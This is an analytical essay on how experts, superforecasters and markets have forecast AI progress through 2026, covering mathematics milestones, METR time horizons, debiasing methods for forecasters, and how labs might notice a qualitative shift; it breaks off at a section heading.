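In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a fixed panel every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its 339 experts, who include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff from leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In the first three surveys, the median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of the AI companies did. (They were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.)

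Most of the panel's forecasts are for 2030 or 2040, so few can be scored yet, but one has already proved too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

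That looks like five years of expected progress in a few weeks, but a reader of the institute's post noted that the relevant set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%, so the model could have been little better than the experts expected for 2026. The forecast was still bad, because the question was about the record score, which luck can raise on a small test.

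Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success, a stricter standard than the 50% Cotra had used. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the horizon then doubled every 212 days, the slowest rate Cotra compared, it would reach nearly 7 hours by the end of December. The experts' median would be accurate only if progress nearly stopped.

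The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares panelists' average forecasts in the same survey with their averages from nine months earlier. Both times, panelists assigned probabilities to levels on a scale of how much AI will matter by 2040, where 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, 8 a technology of the century such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium such as agriculture.

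| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did and closed half the gap between the two groups. On some questions they now expect faster progress than the experts do. They predicted that a model would manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success in 2028, while the experts predicted 2030. The caution that made the superforecasters less accurate in the Persuasion Tournament seems to be gone, at least for software.

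This upward movement is weak evidence that the earlier forecasts were too low. Forecasters who have taken everything into account should be as likely to revise upwards as downwards, because their forecasts should already include any rise they could predict. But a single upward revision may just reflect surprising news. Most of the panel hardly changed their forecasts, while 15% raised them by more than a full point and 11% lowered them by more than a full point.

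The wording of a panel question also led the Forecasting Research Institute to misreport a result. The institute first said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the panelists had estimated what share of their fellow panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed this out, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

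### How the panel forecast a Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven unsolved problems and offered a million dollars for solving each. Mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, when the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve another or give substantial help with it. The median expert estimate was 60% by 2040, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and a quarter below 30%. For 2030 the medians were 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters.

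Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, explained his answers of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The 2% came mainly from the Clay institute's rules, not from his view of AI. The institute waits at least two years after publication before recognising a solution, so a problem could count by 2027 only if somebody had published the answer by the end of 2025.

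In September 2026 OpenAI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, a question about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and the Riemann hypothesis was resolved two months later. Mayland's 2% forecast will probably still score very well. He was right by the rules of the question, but a minister who had read "2% by 2027" and relaxed would have been badly misled.

Mayland's forecast for 2030 was higher than the panel's because of a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland gave the remark a lot of weight, even though Hassabis had a product to promote. Hassabis was right about the date to within a few months, although a rival solved the problem first.

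### Daniel Litt's bet

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had thought such claims overblown. In March 2025 he argued about them online with Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, and they made a bet. Besiroglu staked $250 that by 2030 AI would be able to write, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal. Litt staked $750 that it wouldn't, and would judge the quality himself.

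The professor conceded his bet against AI's math skills at the start of August 2026, less than 18 months into a bet that was supposed to last almost five years. The *Annals* had not yet accepted a paper by an AI, but OpenAI had just announced new results on several old problems, and he expected such a paper very soon. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* (2026), he says he "expected things to move slower than they did".

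His explanation of why he was wrong is more useful than his concession. In 2025 the models already had far more knowledge than any mathematician, and a person with that much knowledge would have been doing excellent research. The models weren't, so he concluded that they lacked some other ability, which he expected to be hard to add. It turned out to be easier to add than he expected, and in some cases unnecessary because the models could compensate with their superhuman strengths.

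He had also assumed that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. He says this is "definitely not true", because the models' best research so far covers only a small part of what mathematicians do. The milestone arrived early and meant less than he had expected. (Cotra had a similar experience. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra describes deciding that a January prediction about AI and top mathematics journals had failed, then finding the case more ambiguous on a closer look.)

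The bet doesn't show that Litt's judgement was poor. At those odds he stood to gain on average as long as his chance of losing was below 25%, and people lose some sensible bets. He also agreed the terms in public, so the record of what he expected doesn't depend on his memory.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It implies that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as one could hope. On May 19, 2026, Scientific American published *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, 2026). On November 20, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the hypothesis with Claude. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that it passed the check.

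Hardly anyone had expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved so soon. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) notes that the central estimate on Metaculus was 2035 only days before the proof, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month before it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Metaculus had pointed to the 2040s as recently as July. The Metaculus figures were somewhat out of date, since many users enter a number and never return to it. The crowd's actual estimate in November was probably earlier than 2035, though still much later than 2026.

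Alpöge's timeline dates the result to 16 November, so for four days the crowd was forecasting the 2030s for something that already existed. Anthropic's model, Claude, did no better. When asked for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05%. In hindsight, its largest mistake was not considering that someone might be asking because a proof had already been found.

Other forecasts were less far off. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the panel's superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. In an undated Metaculus forecast, *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, 182 people put the chance at 58%. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 people gave a median date of December 2035, but that question requires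 an AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result.

*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote while events were fresh, describes a dinner the night before the announcement. Somebody asked whether a proof was still several years away, and was told not to be sure of such things any more, because AI had already proved a weaker version of the hypothesis that autumn. The news did not surprise Aaronson's nine-year-old son.

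### Whether it was a warning sign

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the few milestones that people described as a warning before AI reached it. In 2024 Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said an AI able to prove it "is not one I'd want to meet". On the day the result was announced, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that for decades people had named it above all others as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. In his view, the methods that produced it should work on anything that can be tested definitively, including improvements to AI.

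Sutherland's remark has a recorded date, but people can misremember such warnings. Häggström had planned to cite a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander as another early example, then reread it and found it was about a different problem, P versus NP.

Sutherland's fear, like Hofstadter's view of chess, rested on an assumption about what the task would require. Williams suggests that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Litt's experience is consistent with this, since he found that models could produce excellent papers without all the skills he had thought necessary. But mathematics and programming are a large part of AI research. Nate Soares, who also writes about the dangers of AI, agreed that the proof may have been easier than people thought, but replied that finding much better AI methods might be easier than people think too. Claude,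 unlike Deep Blue, is also a general system. Häggström takes the proof as a sign that the best AI systems may be capable enough at AI research to set off a cycle of self-improvement within months. On that timescale, two uneventful weeks after the announcement are little evidence either way.

### P versus NP

After the proof, attention turned to P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. A practical method for doing so could break the encryption that protects banks, and Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) describes panic about this on social media. Mowshowitz reports that the price on a real-money prediction market implied more than a 50% chance that somebody would settle the question before 2028, up from 5% a week earlier.

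Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though also thinks that 5% had been too low. Whether the jump was reasonable depends on how surprising the Riemann proof was, and how closely the two problems are linked:

new chance = old chance × (chance of the Riemann proof if P versus NP is about to fall) ÷ (overall chance of the Riemann proof)

Suppose traders had given the proof a 10% chance of arriving that autumn. To justify moving the price from 5% to 50%, they would have to believe the proof was certain to arrive if P versus NP was about to be solved, which is too strong an assumption. If they had given the proof a 1% chance, they would need to believe it had only a 10% chance of arriving under the same condition. So a trader could defend the new price only if they had thought the proof very unlikely.

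Raw Story reports that earlier, in October, AI models at OpenAI and later at Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. A specialist at MIT told TechCrunch that computer scientists should take the possibility that P equals NP a little more seriously. Most researchers still expect P and NP to differ, and a proof that they do would not break any codes. If the market was still at 5% after the October result, traders may have underreacted to the technical news and then overreacted to a famous name.

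### Which errors recur

Generalist forecasters with strong records in other areas underestimated AI's abilities in 2021 and again in 2022. Specialists in the tournament underestimated them by less, and people immersed in AI forecast 2025 test scores about as accurately as one could reasonably expect. Most of the large errors came when a new method or model suddenly raised a score. Forecasters then quickly raised their forecasts, sometimes slightly too far, as they did for FrontierMath after o3.

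Overestimates were common outside software. People expected too much of hydrogen, carbon capture, image recognition under attack and public concern. The State of AI Report, an annual review by an investor in the field, has graded its own yearly predictions since 2018 and found that its misses came mostly from expecting things too soon. In 2023, for example, it predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this took longer. Companies and governments can take more than a year to act, while a new model can break a record as soon as it is released.

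The scored questions give far fewer independent cases than there are questions. Scores on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the olympiad all rose as the same language models improved. The forecasters also overlapped. Some people entered both Steinhardt's contest and the tournament, tournament participants read Steinhardt's blog, and Cotra came third in the 2025 survey.

A generous count might give four separate cases in which AI exceeded forecasts: the language models of 2022 and 2023, the reasoning models that began with o1 and o3, revenue growth in 2025, and progress in mathematics in 2026. If each result had been equally likely to land above or below the median forecast, all four would land above it one time in sixteen. That suggests the forecasts tended to be too low, but anyone making such a list already knows the results, and a fair list would include the 2025 test scores, which forecasters predicted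 well. The evidence also covers only one technology over five years of enormous growth in investment, so it can't show how well the same people would forecast if progress slowed.

No long-range forecast of AI's effect on society has come due. The tournament's next batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, the superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the specialists gave it 9%.

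## How forecasters could correct for it

Forecasters who underestimated AI in 2021 and 2022 raised their estimates after new models surprised them. Researchers have tested several ways to improve forecasts before such surprises, some in large experiments. But most of the test questions were about politics, war and the economy, and each method addresses only one or two of the five explanations.

### Training and practice

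In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began sponsoring a contest in which five university teams forecast world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, used the contest to run experiments. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. The team randomly assigned volunteers to a probability course of about 45 minutes or to no training, then asked them for probabilities on questions such as whether Italy's Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The course taught people to find a reference class, average several estimates, extend existing trends and beware of overconfidence.

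The team measured everyone's accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to both answers. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who gives 90% to an event scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

| Tournament year | Average score without training | Average score with probability training | Improvement |
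|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

A person who always gave 54% to the answer that turned out to be right would score 0.42, and one who always gave it 56% would score 0.38. By that measure, the course was worth one to three percentage points a year, which is a good result for less than an hour of training. The averages include only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year, so they are weak evidence about volunteers who lost interest.

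People who came back for another year did no better than newcomers, but in three of the four years those who made more forecasts per question were more accurate. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) also found that frequent updating predicted accuracy. The team grouped together the best 2% of forecasters from the first year and called them superforecasters. In the second year, they made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Forecasters chose how often to update, so frequent updating may be a sign of skill or interest as much as a cause of accuracy.

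Training of this kind addresses only one of the five explanations, cautious extrapolation, and only in part. The course covered extending trends, but Mellers and colleagues do not mention any teaching about compound growth. A second version, which taught people to imagine alternative futures, warned them against "overpredicting change". That is sound advice about world affairs, where most things stay the same over three months, but it could worsen forecasts of a fast-moving technology. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave, on average, less than a 10% chance to the results that AI later achieved.

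### Combining forecasts

Taking the median of many forecasts takes almost no effort, and it works well when people make different mistakes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it improved accuracy in the 2022 tournament by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average participant and one who beats 84% of the others. The medians still did no better than a rule that extended the current trend.

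*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the Good Judgment Project beat the simple average of the crowd's forecasts, partly by combining forecasts better. Its best formula gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted old forecasts, and pushed the combined probability closer to 0 or 100%. Discounting old forecasts would have helped the Metaculus forecast on the Riemann hypothesis, which included guesses that people had entered and never revisited.

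A median cannot correct an error that most of the group shares. If three quarters of the forecasts are too low, the median is too low, and recruiting more people like the current forecasters will not change that. Combining forecasts therefore does little to correct for adaptation or cautious extrapolation, which are thought to push most people in the same direction.

The median can also hide forecasters who think a trend has broken. Suppose seven forecasters expect AI models to manage 16-hour tasks by the end of the year, and three expect 54-hour tasks. The median is 16 hours, the same as if all ten expected 16. A reader who wants early warning of a shift needs to see the three dissenters and how their number changes from month to month.

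### Arguing against one's own forecast

People tend to look for reasons why they are right. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tried to counter this in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Prompting people to consider the opposite possibility corrected their judgements more than asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

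Later results are weaker. *Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023) tested the technique in a registered report, a study whose plan reviewers approve before the researchers collect data. Asking people to consider the opposite did not significantly reduce their tendency to judge evidence more favorably when it supported their views, although it had in the first of the 1984 experiments. In *‘Consider the Opposite’*, van Brussel, Timmermans and colleagues (2020) compared ways of teaching the technique and found no difference between the groups when people had to apply it to new kinds of problem.

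The technique may work better on numbers. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, volunteers judged a supplier after seeing a high rating of its past performance. Those who also had to consider the opposite estimated a 68% likelihood of using it again, compared with 74% for the others. They also rated it lower on cost but not on service. The effects were small, about 0.3 standard deviations, and the difference in likelihood would not have been statistically significant under the stricter two-sided test that most researchers use.

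*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that people who think of an opposite case may simply average it with their first judgment. That would help a forecaster whose first estimate was too low, but it would also lower the estimate of one who had correctly seen that something unusual was happening.

For technology, the exercise would mean assuming an answer and explaining it. Before settling on a median of 24 hours for AI's time horizon, Ajeya Cotra could have supposed that the true figure would be 100 hours and asked why. The obvious reason would have been the faster pace of 2025, which Cotra knew about but did not think of. The exercise could therefore help with cautious extrapolation when the forecaster already knows the overlooked fact. It would help much less with uses that nobody has thought of yet.

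### Written predictions and scheduled reviews

Forecasters who write down a number, a date and their reasoning have some protection against hindsight bias. The record also helps against adaptation, because it shows what seemed impressive or unlikely a year earlier.

Cotra's forecasts from January 2026 show how this can work. By March, Cotra had raised the time horizon forecast from 24 hours to more than 100, but still put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year at about 10%. Full automation meant that a company could fire all its human researchers and engineers and lose only a quarter of its speed. Other forecasters had told Cotra that 10% seemed a bit high, according to the review on Planned Obsolescence. Without the January list, Cotra might have remembered only a general feeling of having been too cautious.

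There is little experimental evidence that reviewing past forecasts improves later ones. The Good Judgment Project taught people to do post-mortems and later asked them to tag the principles behind each forecast. Forecasts tagged with post-mortems had the worst average score of all ten principles, but probably because people do post-mortems after bad forecasts. The case for reviews rests more on evidence about feedback in general. Mellers and colleagues point out that weather forecasters, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors are well calibrated, and that they all find out quickly and repeatedly whether they were right. Someone who forecasts the economic effect of a technology over twenty years finds out perhaps twice in a career.

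Forecasters should review their predictions on fixed dates as well as after surprises. Cotra revisited the forecast because a new model had reached half of the December figure by February. A forecaster who reviews only when progress is faster than expected will revise upwards every time and may eventually overshoot, without ever looking at the predictions that were too high.

### Choosing the reference class

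In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he led in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgement and decision-making. The team members privately estimated how long they needed, and their answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this but had still guessed about two years, and the book took eight.

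Kahneman calls the first estimate the inside view, because it starts from the details of the case, and the second the outside view, because it starts from similar past cases. He admits that the second estimate's accuracy was "surely a fluke". *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that the inside view makes forecasts too optimistic. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes how planners apply the outside view to public works, and quotes the American Planning Association's advice to use it alongside traditional methods.

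The forecasting contest offers some support too. When trained forecasters reported which of ten principles they had used, using comparison classes was associated with the best average score. But the forecasters chose when to use them, and may have done so on questions where good comparisons were easy to find.

Kahneman's team was planning its own project, and people are often too optimistic about their own plans. Someone judging a new technology from outside may instead expect too little, and their forecast depends heavily on which past cases they count as similar. Suppose a forecaster in January 2026 wanted to know what to expect from AI.

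| Reference class | What happened | What a forecaster might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| All the innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought "very likely" in 1967 | Fewer than half arrived on time | Discount confident predictions heavily |
| Computing and communications innovations on the same list | About 80% arrived on time | Discount them lightly |
| Electric motors, as a general-purpose technology | Large productivity gains after about forty years | Expect large effects, but not this decade |
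| AI models from 2019 to 2025 | Time horizon grew about 3.3-fold a year | About 16 hours by the end of 2026 |
| AI models in 2025 alone | Time horizon grew about 11-fold a year | About 54 hours by the end of 2026 |

The rows measure partly different things. The 1967 list is about whether an invention appears, the factories are about when it brings economic gains, and the last two rows are about how fast it improves. A forecaster could therefore accept both the third and fifth rows without contradiction. The class of general-purpose technologies also includes only successes, since nobody gives that name to an invention that failed, and the 2025 class contains only one year.

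Forecasters who use ordinary years as their reference class can also miss changes in a trend. Suppose a growth rate stays the same in nineteen years out of twenty and changes in the other. A forecaster who projects the usual rate will do well in most years but miss the change. The forecaster can instead ask how often the rate changes, start with a one in twenty chance of a change in any given year, and raise or lower that estimate as measurements come in.

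### Weighing two growth rates

The February 2026 measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 gives a real example of this. A forecaster in late 2025 might have thought it equally likely that AI's time horizon was doubling every 7 months or every 3.5 months. The starting point is Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the newer of METR's two task sets. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later, and METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

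The slow rate predicts 5.33 × 2^(2.5 ÷ 7), or 6.8 hours, and the fast rate 5.33 × 2^(2.5 ÷ 3.5), or 8.8 hours. The measurement beat both. To find out how strongly it favours the fast rate, the forecaster needs to know how far off a measurement like this usually is. Growth multiplies, so it makes sense to work with logarithms. If the errors on that scale follow a normal curve, a 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, and an interval from 5.3 to 66 means that one standard error is a factor of about 1.9. The likelihood of the measurement under each rate is then proportional to:

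e^(−distance² ÷ 2)

where the distance is the gap between the predicted and measured values, in standard errors.

| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the measurement | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted time horizon in February | 6.8 hours | 8.8 hours |
| Distance from the measured 12 hours | 0.88 standard errors | 0.49 standard errors |
| Relative likelihood | 0.68 | 0.89 |
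| Weight after the measurement | 43% | 57% |

The ratio of the two likelihoods is 0.89 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.3, so the odds on the fast rate rise from even to about 1.3 to 1. A forecaster who first gave the fast rate a 20% chance would now give it about 25%.

The normal curve is a rough fit because the interval extends much further above 12 hours than below. Both predictions are below the measurement, so the lower half of the interval matters more. Using only that half gives a ratio of about 1.9 and a weight of 65%, which is still a modest shift for a result that startled many people.

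The forecast for the end of the year barely changes either. The slow rate implies 16 hours and the fast one 54, and their weighted midpoint on a logarithmic scale rises from 29 hours to 32. But someone who gives even odds to the two rates should put at least a 20% chance on 54 hours or more, and Cotra's 80th percentile in January was only about 40. Giving weight to both rates would have widened the stated range before any new model appeared.

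This calculation weighs the two rates and ignores the possibility that Opus 4.6 was a one-off jump. A forecaster who takes the 12 hours at face value and extrapolates from it over the remaining ten months gets 32 hours at the slow rate and 87 at the fast one. Cotra's new guess of more than 100 hours must therefore have rested on other evidence too.

More precise measurements would help a great deal. If METR had had enough long tasks to halve the standard error, the same 12-hour estimate would have raised the weight on the fast rate to 74%. Waiting also helps because the gap between the two predictions grows. A single measurement after a full year, as imprecise as February's but exactly on the fast trend, would raise that weight to about 85%.

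The method addresses the system neglect that Massey and Wu found by making the forecaster write down the reliability of the signal and the chance of a change before deciding how surprised to be. Both numbers are still guesses, and the true rate may not be either of the two listed.

### Measurements that change between versions

All of this assumes that a time horizon of 12 hours means the same thing in 2026 as it would have in 2024. Costa (2026) doubts this in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. He audited the public record for 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and compared the scores of the seven that METR had measured on both its old and new sets of tasks. Scores on the new set were more spread out. On a logarithmic scale, a difference of 1 on the old set corresponded to a difference of 1.2 on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39).

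If that estimate is right, models that doubled their time horizon every 7 months on the old tasks would seem to double it every 5.8 months on the new ones. The slow forecast for the end of 2026 would rise from 16 hours to 21, even though the models would be no better. Anyone who combined the old and new scores into one trend would see an acceleration that came partly from the change of test. However, the estimate is based on only seven systems, and at the lower end of its interval the distortion almost disappears.

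Costa also complains that there is little independent evidence. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a time horizon and an estimate of the computing power used to train them, so anyone who forecasts AI's abilities from computing power has very few cases to use. METR supplied 73% of the measurements in his record, so errors in its methods would affect most of the data at once. He does not blame METR, whose careful notes on its own changes made the audit possible. His figures describe only a sample he selected, not everything that has been published.

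He concludes that forecasting is still possible if forecasters treat the test and its version as part of the forecast. They can do the simplest part themselves by writing down which version they mean. For the rest, test makers would need to run the same models on the old and new versions. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion in METR's scale would take about 31 models.

### Whether any method helps people notice a break

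Nobody has shown that any of these methods helps people recognise a qualitative shift while it is happening. The experiments on training, teams and combining forecasts measured accuracy on ordinary events, most of them a few months away. The experiments on considering the opposite measured how people judge arguments, other people and suppliers.

One question in the forecasting contest hints at a possible drawback. In September 2011 Mellers and colleagues asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question and untrained individuals 1.31, the scores they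 would have received for saying 15% and 19% throughout. Events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so a single question proves nothing about the training. But it does show how starting from past cases and lowering the estimate each quiet week can leave forecasters further off when something unusual happens.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, treats the lack of feedback as a basic problem. Nobody can score forecasts of human-level AI until it arrives, and the leading tests of AI often stop being informative within two years. The study recommends forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, and monitoring that can "detect discontinuities rather than just extrapolate trends". Frequent tournaments would give forecasters practice at predicting AI itself and produce many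 more forecasts that can be scored. They would not settle who is right about the long run, because, as the study warns, people can be well calibrated on precise, short-term questions and badly calibrated on vague, long-term ones.

Researchers could test whether these methods help people recognize shifts. They could take old records of technologies, such as solar prices, internet traffic or scores on retired AI tests, and remove the names and dates. Some of the trends would break and others would not. Volunteers, randomly assigned to one of the methods or to none, would see the records one year at a time and estimate each year how likely it was that the old trend had ended. The unbroken trends would matter as much as the broken ones, because without them a method that made people expect change everywhere would look successful.

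## How AI labs could notice a qualitative shift

The people who build AI models see them first. Companies knew about GPT-4's test scores and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, before these results surprised outside forecasters. Insiders should therefore be the first to notice a qualitative shift, but they also see the models every day and judge them with tests and impressions that can mislead.

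### Why insiders might miss it

Somebody who works on a model sees many slightly better versions of it in a year, and their sense of what is normal can shift with each one, as fishers' sense of a normal fish stock seems to shift when stocks change. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a different reason why experts might miss a large change. Companies pay AI engineers to do things that are only just possible, so the work always feels hard. He asked on Twitter how old a research result with neural networks had to be before one graduate student could reproduce it in a week, and the most common answer was five years. By then the engineers have moved on to something harder, so an expert who waits for the work to feel easy before concluding that something has changed may never reach that conclusion.

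Yudkowsky also points out that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky chose this example knowing how it ended, so it shows that insiders can be badly wrong but not how often they are.

Test scores should be a check on impressions, but models keep reaching the top of the tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that measuring what the models can do is getting harder. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a guide to the documents Anthropic published with its Mythos model in April 2026, reports that the model had "saturated" the existing tests of hacking ability.

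Insiders can also misjudge how much the models help with their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

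The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Even if the slowdown was only 2%, the programmers' estimates were off by more than 20 percentage points, so the misjudgement is better established than the slowdown. METR (2025) also considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a stronger conclusion than "AI slows down developers".

The slowdown appears to be over. In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that ten people from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI (between 38% less and 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (between 15% less and 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Many programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, which one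 compared to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed were also holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

Programmers' refusals to work without AI may be better evidence of a shift than the task timings. In the spring of 2025, METR could find experienced programmers willing to give up AI on half their tasks, but a few months later it struggled to. Lower pay explains some of this, since METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50.

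The programmers in the original trial overestimated AI rather than underestimating it, reporting a 20% gain while they were losing time. They would probably have reported much the same if the gain had been real, so such reports are a poor guide to when things changed. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had the trial in mind. Knowing about an error may therefore change people's answers, although nobody knows whether the staff's estimates were more accurate.

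Counting output avoids relying on opinions, but the counts still need interpreting. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa calculates that this implies an individual researcher became a little more than twice as productive. Another note reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed a standard automated test.

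### The argument about fire alarms

A lab may not act even if its staff have noticed something. Yudkowsky builds his essay around an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of the eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. If three students each reacted independently at the 75% rate, at least one would speak up in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

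Yudkowsky thinks the students feared looking foolish. He argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. He predicted that nothing would do the same for artificial general intelligence, and that experts would keep arguing about each new achievement until AGI arrived.

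Eliezer Yudkowsky once asked a conference panel, which had been agreeing that human-level AI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. The panel fell silent. Then one member said that no system would reach 80 or 90% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, on which the best score was then between 50 and 60%. Within a few months, a system scored about 70%. The question is useful inside a lab because it makes people commit to a prediction that can turn out to be wrong.

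So far, people have reacted to the Riemann proof as he predicted. They had named such a proof as a warning sign years in advance, but within days of the announcement they disagreed about whether it was one.

In *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021) questions whether people need an alarm. Governments and scientists acted on the ozone hole, nuclear weapons and the risks of genetic engineering without any single moment when worry became respectable. She also argues that much of what an alarm does comes in degrees and that people could build one. One reader replied that this supports Yudkowsky, since shared signals take effort to set up and people shouldn't expect one unless someone has made that effort.

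A student in the smoke experiment may have stayed seated because they took the calm of two companions as evidence that the smoke was harmless, rather than out of shame. A lab doesn't have to know which explanation is right, because an anonymous poll of its staff, with the results shown to everyone, would help in both cases. Worried people would learn that they aren't alone, or that their calm colleagues are only copying one another.

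A reader of Yudkowsky's essay added that people leave a building when the alarm sounds partly because schools drilled them to. In March 2026, METR described a similar drill, a two-hour exercise in which its researchers worked as though they had AI models with a time horizon of about 200 hours. Nobody seems to have measured whether such exercises help people recognise a real shift.

### Capability thresholds

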